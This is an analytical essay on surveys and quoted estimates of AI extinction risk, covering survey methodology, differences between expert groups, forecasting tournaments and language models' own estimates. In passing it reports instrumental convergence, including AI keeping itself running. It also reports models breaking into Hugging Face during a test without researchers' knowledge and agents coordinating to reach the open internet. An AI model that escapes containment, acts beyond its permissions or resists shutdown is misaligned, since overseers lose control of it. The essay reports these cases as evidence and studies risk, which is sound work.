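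Still, opinion moved much less than the doubled median suggests. In 2023, 51.4% of the people who got the control version answered 10% or more. For the other two versions, the share was between 41.2% and 50%. Weighted by the number of answers, the share across all three versions was 44–48%, compared with 51% in 2024. An increase of three to seven points was enough to double the median because people tend to give round numbers. Few answer 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until about half of the group answers 10% or more, then jumps to 10%.

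The mean for the three versions together rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. But the response rate fell by a third, and a slightly different mix of people could easily move the mean by a point or two.

The other answers from 2024 are mixed. The share who wanted AI progress to be "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, which fits with growing worry. But the share who thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Respondents also gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, instead of 2047. An earlier arrival would be a reason to answer higher on the hundred-year version of the question, but not in itself on the general version,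 which has no date. On balance there was probably a small rise.

The earlier paper reports that one respondent in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome in 2023, and Portfolio reports that 26% did in 2024. The first figure comes from the five-way question and the second from the direct questions, so the difference is not evidence that opinion changed.

### Who didn't answer

The most common objection to the surveys is that worried researchers may be more likely to take part. Grace answers it at length in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ.

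She first shows that people who started the survey and gave up don't explain the median answer of 5%. Suppose the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried. Including them would move the true median to what is now the 47.5th percentile, where the answer is still 5%. If another 5%, also the least worried, had skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile, where the answer is also 5%.

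It can't settle the matter of the 85% who never answered anything, because if all of them would have said zero, the true median would be zero. Here Grace relies on several weaker pieces of evidence:

- The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have known what they were accepting or refusing.
- In 2022 the team varied the logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and got similar response rates. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.
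- Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety specialists can't have been a large part of the sample.
- The respondents who had thought little about the subject, whose median was the same as everyone's, are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about it.

The differences the team could measure between groups are small and partly cancel out. Women were about two thirds as likely as average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys attract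 too many people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only half of all the researchers invited held that view, those who did must have been about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of, for example, 17.3% and 12.7%. So the true median could be a little below 5% without the "massive bias" that Grace considers an implausible explanation for the results.

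The difference in response rates would have to be far larger to make the worry disappear. Even if the 37.8% who gave at least 10% had been twice as likely to answer as everyone else, people with that view would still make up about 23% of the researchers invited.

Direct evidence about why people refuse is limited. In 2024 the team let them explain through a link, and 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. Grace thinks people like them might make up at most about a tenth of non-respondents. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the 57.8% would fall to about 53%, and the median would not change. Non-response therefore remains a reason to distrust the exact median, but not the finding that a large minority of researchers give disaster at least a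 10% chance.

### Who paid

A second suspicion is that the team wants results that please its funders. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

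Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money was paid to respondents to raise the response rate. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because people who share their funders' worries don't need an incentive to look for them. But the team registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey and has since published the questions, the anonymous answers and the code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis and check for slanting. The funders' outlook could still affect the choice of topics, though the 2023 survey included questions on misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control as well as extinction.

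### Putting extinction into people's heads

Scientific American also objects to the wording, arguing that a question about extinction promotes the idea of extinction. All four questions mention extinction, either as the outcome or as the example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent who had been thinking about biased hiring software may then feel she should give extinction a probability of a few per cent.

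Grace doesn't reply to this directly in her FAQ. Her nearest answer is that four different questions gave similar medians. But if the word "extinction" raises people's answers, it does so in all four, so comparing them can't reveal the effect. She also points out that half of the respondents had answered a question about everyday risks before the survey first mentioned extinction. The team chose that half at random, so anyone with the published answers could test for the effect by checking whether its members gave lower probabilities of extinction than the rest.

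The objection has not yet been refuted, and the survey's own results give it some support, because the mean fell from 16% to 9% when respondents also had to consider good outcomes. The few mentions of existential risk in University College London's survey don't settle whether the objection is right, because its open question asked researchers only for their greatest worry.

Grace agrees with the critics that the direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how respondents divided their answers between the two. She mentions some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. A headline about a "5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what the survey found.

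### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

The final objection is that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. The 2023 paper largely concedes this, and its results include an example of the problem.

Some respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, and their combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116. AI Impacts defines HLMI as covering every task, and occupations consist of tasks, so machines that reach HLMI should be able to do every occupation. The two forecasts are therefore very hard to reconcile, and *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* objects that the contrast "makes no sense". The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round, with dates of 2042 and 2098. *Artificial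 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the 2023 gap look less contradictory than it was by quoting Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which requires machines to do only "most human professions", instead of AI Impacts' own.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Respondents' answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were asked for the year it would reach that chance, and 34 years away when they were asked for the chance of HLMI by certain years. The team averages the two, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is more accurate, but the resulting date depends on the choice to average them.

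If rewording a question can move a date by decades, it could presumably move a probability of extinction too. Among the wordings AI Impacts tried in 2023, the highest mean answer was about twice the lowest. All of them asked for percentages, so comparing them can't show whether researchers would answer differently if asked for odds, as the Forecasting Research Institute found the public did.

Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they should prompt more careful analysis. Like Shapira, she argues that nobody can avoid guessing, and she adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a fair defence of surveying researchers, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 2% or 15%.

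Her other argument holds even if the researchers are bad at forecasting. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and some found that reassuring. Thousands of researchers have now reported such worries, which refutes the claim as long as they are right about their own beliefs.

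## Choosing whom to ask: why groups of experts differ

Median p(doom) varies so much between groups that the choice of whom to ask can largely determine the answer. The medians below range from 0.12%, or about one in 800, to around 50%.

| Who answered | When | What they gave a probability to | People | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 169, with the experts | 2.13% |
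| AI experts in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | The same | 169, with the superforecasters | 12% |
| AI sceptics in a joint project | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 11 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the same project | April–May 2023 | The same | 11 | 20% |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment (no date) | 1,321 | 5% |
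| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% |
| Audience of a talk at Harvard, beforehand | March 2026 | As for the AI researchers, if AI companies go largely unimpeded | 89 | 40–60% |
| Superforecasters on a standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 60 on the panel | 2.4% |
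| Experts on the same panel | May–June 2026 | The same | Over 300 on the panel | 5% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | 50 | None given |
| Language models | November 2026 | As for the AI researchers | 241 models | 10% |

Some of this range arises because the groups were asked about different events. The summit's question didn't mention AI, and one attendee attributed most of their probability to things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The tournament and panel questions count only deaths, so they exclude a permanent AI takeover that leaves everyone alive. An attendee who expects that kind of takeover could give 25% at the summit and 2% on the panel without contradicting themselves.

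The Nordic survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet is hard to summarize in one number. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak. Still others thought too little is known to make an estimate, so a median would have to leave them out.

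In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This finding can't be converted into a p(doom), because a researcher whose p(doom) is 2% may want a slowdown, while one whose p(doom) is 20% may oppose it because she expects a rival country to carry on.

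### The same question, four years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran both the 2022 tournament and the standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's Karger explains that the tournament asked separately about extinction and "catastrophic risk", the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel used almost the same definition of catastrophe, so the answers can be compared. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the 2026 figures.

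| AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The tournament's expert figure comes from AI specialists, while the panel also includes dozens of economists and more than a hundred people who work on AI policy. The panel's much lower figure may therefore reflect who was asked more than a change in experts' views. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, but only to one in 1,000. About half of the time had run out by then, so the implied risk per year became almost twenty times as high.

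Experts disagree partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An expert who is sure of rapid progress may therefore give a figure close to the tournament experts' 12% while agreeing with the rest of the panel about how dangerous such AI would be.

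Superforecasters put a slightly higher probability than experts on AI doing serious harm, but only about half the experts' probability on it killing a tenth of humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Some panelists explained that they expected warning events to bring in protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity.

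Experts can also seem far more worried when asked about one danger at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. FRI's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of a $100 billion disaster, or of just 50 deaths, by 2031. The risks do overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but someone who considers each danger separately may also forget how much probability she has already assigned to the others.

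### Why worried people end up in the same room

People choose their work partly by what they think is important. Suppose that 500 young researchers have a p(doom) of 2% and another 500 have a p(doom) of 20%, and that 1% of the less worried group and 10% of the more worried group go into AI safety. The safety field then has five people at 2% and fifty at 20%, so its median is 20%. Of the 945 who work on something else, 495 are at 2%, so their median is 2%. Career choice alone has made the medians differ by a factor of ten, without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

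The summit's organisers described its 59 respondents as self-selected and likely to lean towards concern, and included only people who let their answers be shared. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures associated with those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, which may well be true but doesn't address how people were invited. Another commenter noted that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to work on its risks, and that those who worry about present-day harm often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such an event. Attendees' answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

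Selection also lowers the p(doom) estimates of people who build AI. Someone who thinks the technology will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to choose other work, so the AI Impacts respondents aren't a neutral sample either. They may also have financial reasons to give low answers. Superforecasters come closest to a group that wasn't selected for its opinion of AI, since they qualify by their forecasting record on other questions.

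Selection doesn't make a group wrong. An engineer who suspects that a bridge is unsafe is more likely than her colleagues to inspect it, and afterwards she knows more about the bridge than they do. But selection does make a head count nearly worthless as evidence. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so we learn little from the fact that most of these researchers are worried, and we have to ask what their research found.

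Experts' profession seems to matter much less than their level of concern. FRI made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in the panel's first three rounds. Only 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The questions were about AI progress and adoption, though, so the professions could still differ about extinction.

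### Do the unworried just not know the arguments?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers another explanation, which is that some experts know less than others about AI safety concepts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goals are. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas like this, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by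 explaining its basic concepts.

The differences between groups are large. Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated an average rating of 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, which is ten people at most. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, the one Field belonged to, where they will have come across the vocabulary of AI safety.

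Even in a larger sample, the correlation couldn't show whether reading about instrumental convergence makes people worry, because people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. In the Harvard audience, described below, people who had heard a lot about the risk beforehand didn't arrive with higher estimates than those who had heard little. That is only weak evidence against Field, because experts who know the arguments and dismiss them were unlikely to attend a talk about human extinction.

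### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion hardly narrowed the gap in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments was not its main cause. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again, with fewer people and more time, to see whether the gap would shrink. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposing sides of a dispute carry out a study together. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. FRI picked the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

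For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments.

FRI found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. A commenter on the results disagreed in part, noting that the concerned group's own summary began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, while the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left it out. The omission is significant because Nate Soares uses this argument to get from a long list of steps to a high p(doom).

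The two groups agreed on some long-term forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that someone will develop AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They also gave similar odds, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. They differed over when AI will replace humans as the main force that shapes the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

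The different dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. One commenter thought the result seriously weakened the concerned side's case, because an argument that fails to persuade a group of clever people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This objection has some merit, but the sceptics distrusted such arguments in general, so they would probably have kept their views whether this one was good or bad. Their response is therefore informative only to the extent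 that this distrust is a reliable guide, and nobody has a record of how reliable it is for unprecedented events.

The definition also contributed to the gap between the groups. Besides extinction, the project counted only a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A commenter who takes AI takeover seriously thought this covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. For someone like him, p(doom) in the usual sense would be about four times the answer under this definition.

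FRI had hoped to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, participants expected it to close 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to Insider.gr, METR and OpenAI later described hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. The panel had answered its questions on catastrophe by 10 June, before the break-in. If the superforecasters' figures are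 the same the next time FRI asks, it will be unclear what kind of demonstration would change their minds.

### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers' views are easier to change. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his and Yudkowsky's book. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event.

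| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but people ticked ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people ticked the same range both times. The survey told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers too.

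Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to agree with him, though the poll was anonymous. Only two of the ten "experts" moved down, too few to draw a conclusion from. The pattern among everyone else is more convincing, and a simple explanation is that an argument has its effect the first time someone hears it. On that account, the superforecasters and the concerned experts had already heard most of the arguments that could persuade them before they met. A talk by a good speaker on the opposite side might have lowered the newcomers' estimates just as easily, which would be easy to test.

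### Who has been right so far?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on AI and other subjects that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

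Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, though the experts were somewhat closer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored far higher than the forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

This should make people a little more suspicious of forecasts that rely on AI improving slowly. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who misjudges when AI will reach an exam result can still be right about what happens afterwards. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, so learning that it will come ten years sooner needn't change their estimate for 2100 by much. It should matter more for their forecast date of 2450, if that date reflects the same feeling that things take a long time. Most of the project's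 questions resolve in 2030, and FRI leaves open how much anyone should trust the winning side's forecasts for 2100.

No accuracy record therefore justifies consulting only one group. Superforecasters are the better choice for an estimate from people who weren't selected for their views on AI risk, and safety researchers for an explanation of how a disaster might happen. Anyone who consults both groups would do better to publish their medians separately. Averaging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, which would have looked wrong to nearly everyone in the project.

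### Asking panelists about the panel

Some of the panel's questions have no official answer to look up. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists, and for the year in which that will happen. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's year is 2050. This method makes the question scoreable, but it mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about colleagues. A panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2032 might answer 2040 because she expects the others to argue about the definition for eight years.

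Her answer is at least about the probability and date of a definite event. For the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, panelists instead predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and FRI at first reported those shares as probabilities. A panelist who somehow knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030, and saw that it would fall between two of the scenarios' descriptions, could confidently predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". His answer would reflect the vagueness of the descriptions, since he would have no uncertainty about AI. An automatically generated summary under FRI's announcement still gives the average share for "rapid" as a 23% chance.

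The forecasts of mass death avoid this problem, since people can count the dead, but colleagues' opinions can still affect them in another way. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. It is sensible to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their minds, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group's forecast can stay the same long after the evidence has changed.

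### Asking the machines

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

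The models' answers differed less than the humans' partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out variation, while each human answered once. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 4.6 points for the models and 23 for the humans. Judging by how much the models' answers varied between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6, still only about a quarter of the human figure.

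241 models that agree sound like 241 witnesses, but they learned from much the same text. When *n* judgments have errors that are correlated with each other by *r*, their average is worth about as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judgments. With *r* = 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. Even with *r* = 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. Nobody has measured *r* here, but there are signs that it is high. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so some of the answers may be little more than a blurred memory of the human numbers. Kauk also thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers train models to respond. The same formula applies to people who read the same forum and go to the same conferences.

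The match with the 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey is probably a coincidence. Those results came out in September 2026, and half of the models were released before 5 March. Unlike the researchers, the models were also given a list of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples, which may have raised the models' answers.

Two of the results don't look like simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same estimate but a higher upper limit. The better models may be starting to assess the risk independently, or they may equally be better at reproducing the human survey's mean of 16%. Kauk also warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability.

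The AI systems in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project involving Philip Tetlock, answer a question closer to the panel's. Their upper limits for AI killing around a billion people, 0.5% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, are compatible with the 0.3% and 2% that the panel's experts gave for a tenth of humanity. But this adds little support to the experts' view if the systems had access to the experts' forecasts. Kauk suggests testing the 10% for such copying by withholding all published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar answer.

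## Reading a quoted number: precise credence or shorthand

Most people first see a p(doom) in a news story, without the question that prompted it or any follow-up. The number may be a credence that the speaker has worked out and would defend, or it may be shorthand for something vaguer, such as "this worries me a lot" or "nobody knows". The statements behind the panic of September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which.

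### What Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton committed themselves to

Jacob Coxon gave no probability. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what his colleagues believe, and "could" fits any chance above zero, so humanity's survival into 2031 wouldn't show that he was wrong. He was no more specific the next day in the interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), where he called the word doom "kind of silly" and said that serious leaders in the industry expect "the potential for human extinction".

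Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, also supported Coxon without giving a number. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. An anonymous staff survey could at least check the second claim.

Evan Hubinger was much more definite: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He named an outcome (the death of all humans), a cause (AI) and a deadline (September 2036). But ">10%" has no upper limit, so 11% and 60% both fit. He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill all humans, although "it" refers back to a sentence saying that AI "could kill all humans", which might mean only that AI will be able to. Gulf Daily News points out that he didn't explain how it would happen.

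According to Financial Express, Hubinger later added that the risk from today's models is low, so his estimate depends on what companies build next. If he isn't sure that anyone will build superintelligence by 2036, his probability of extinction given superintelligence is presumably higher than the number he gave. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that such estimates aren't measurements.

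Harford reports that in a recent BBC interview, Geoffrey Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton had given two numbers of his own in 2024, but here he was only saying that 10% isn't a foolish answer. He might have said the same about 3% or 30%. His two statements are consistent, because a guess can be reasonable even if nobody has a method for improving it.

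Paul Christiano's 2023 list gave probabilities of doom to the nearest percentage point, but this time he too described the risk in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than his list did, but it doesn't show whether his probability has gone up.

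### What a number can be shorthand for

The preference for round numbers that made the AI Impacts median jump from 5% to 10% also affects individual answers. Someone choosing among 5%, 10% and 20% may say 10% for anything between about 7% and 14%. This ordinary rounding does little harm as long as nobody treats 10% and 12% as a disagreement.

Other answers are further from a credence. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gave 10–90% in 2023. This range is too wide to calculate much with, but it does put Leike in disagreement with both Yann LeCun, who called doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is above 95%. It is best read as a statement that the matter is open and serious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same in 2025, when he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". At least one list of estimates prints this as ">0%", which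 would also fit a risk of one in a trillion and leaves out Altman's point that people should take the risk seriously.

Extra digits don't make an answer more precise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%. These put humanity's chances of survival at one in 1,000 and one in 100 million, which differ by a factor of 100,000. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify the last few nines, and he probably just means that he is very sure. Grady Booch, a software engineer, similarly conveyed his confidence that the risk is tiny by comparing it to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner.

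People can also use the same number to express opposite moods. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said her p(doom) of 15% made her a techno-optimist. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024; reposted 2026) that her remark bewildered experts. They add that they would want a number about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. Khan may have been comparing herself with the people who had asked her, some of whom probably had a p(doom) far above 15%.

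A number can also show which group the speaker belongs to. Kevin Roose, in The New York Times in 2023, and Isaac King, in his post against the term, both treat talk of p(doom) partly as a sign that the speaker is among those who have thought seriously about AI risk. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and suspect that in the AI safety community, a high number has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If so, people should give lower numbers when their answers aren't tied to their names. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers, most of them outside that community, and published the answers anonymously, yet the mean was still about 16%. A wish to impress other safety researchers can't explain much of that figure, but it could explain why someone says 40% on a podcast and would write 25% on a form.

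Axios says a 10% p(doom) inside an AI laboratory may be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. People outside hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport reacted to Hubinger's post this way. The insiders' meaning is less reassuring than it may sound, because passengers who learned that 10% meant the engineers had no idea whether the plane was safe would still have good reason not to board.

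### Telling a credence from a figure of speech

An interviewer can find out how much thought is behind a number by asking follow-up questions, for example about nested events. Extinction within ten years is part of extinction by 2100, which is part of "extinction or disempowerment by 2100", so each probability should be at least as high as the one before. Christiano's list passes this test because his parts add up to his totals. To be consistent, Hubinger must give more than 10% to all three events.

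An answer that stays the same for every time frame is also suspicious. Someone who gives 10% for the next decade, 10% by 2100 and 10% for all time is being consistent if she thinks the next decade will settle the matter. But if she can't explain that, she would probably answer 10% to any question about AI and doom.

Another check is to ask again later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, gave 70% in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It, and 70–80% in 2025, which looks like a settled opinion. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that he was above 80% but had been at about 20% two years earlier. Both numbers may have been careful, since a lot had happened in AI in between. Still, going from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. To justify that, what he learned in those two years has to be about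 16 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't, and an interviewer could ask him what it was. If someone's answer moves that far in a week without any news, it wasn't a precise credence.

The width of a range is also informative if the speaker explains it. Hubinger gave a lower limit, so an interviewer could ask him for an upper one. People who have thought about the question can usually give some reason for their limits.

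The hardest check on a quoted number is whether the person acts on it. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, but this doesn't show that Coxon thinks the risk is higher. Hubinger leads research on preventing the disaster he describes, and someone who gives it a 10% chance could sensibly stay to do that work. Private decisions are no better evidence when the number is low, because a 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, which should affect a person's pension savings only about as much as a one-point change in interest rates.

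Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the sceptic has to pay first. For example, they could pay a worried person $100 now and get it back, plus a premium, if humanity still exists in ten years. Ignoring ordinary interest, someone with a p(doom) of *p* over that period should be willing to repay up to 100/(1 − *p*) dollars, which is $2,000 at 95%, $111 at 10% and $101 at 1%. The bet can test whether someone means 95% literally, because hardly anyone would otherwise promise to repay 20 times a loan. It can't distinguish 10% from 1%, because ordinary interest and the risk of default would obscure the $10 difference. Most of the numbers AI researchers give are in the range where their actions reveal very little about how literally they mean them.

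### How numbers change as people repeat them

News outlets misreported Hubinger's 10% in several ways within weeks. L'Express attributed it to Coxon, reporting that he was convinced of a 10% probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years. The mistake is easy to make because Coxon's resignation was the news and Hubinger's reply contained the number. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* kept Hubinger's name but described him as a former Anthropic researcher, although only Coxon had left.

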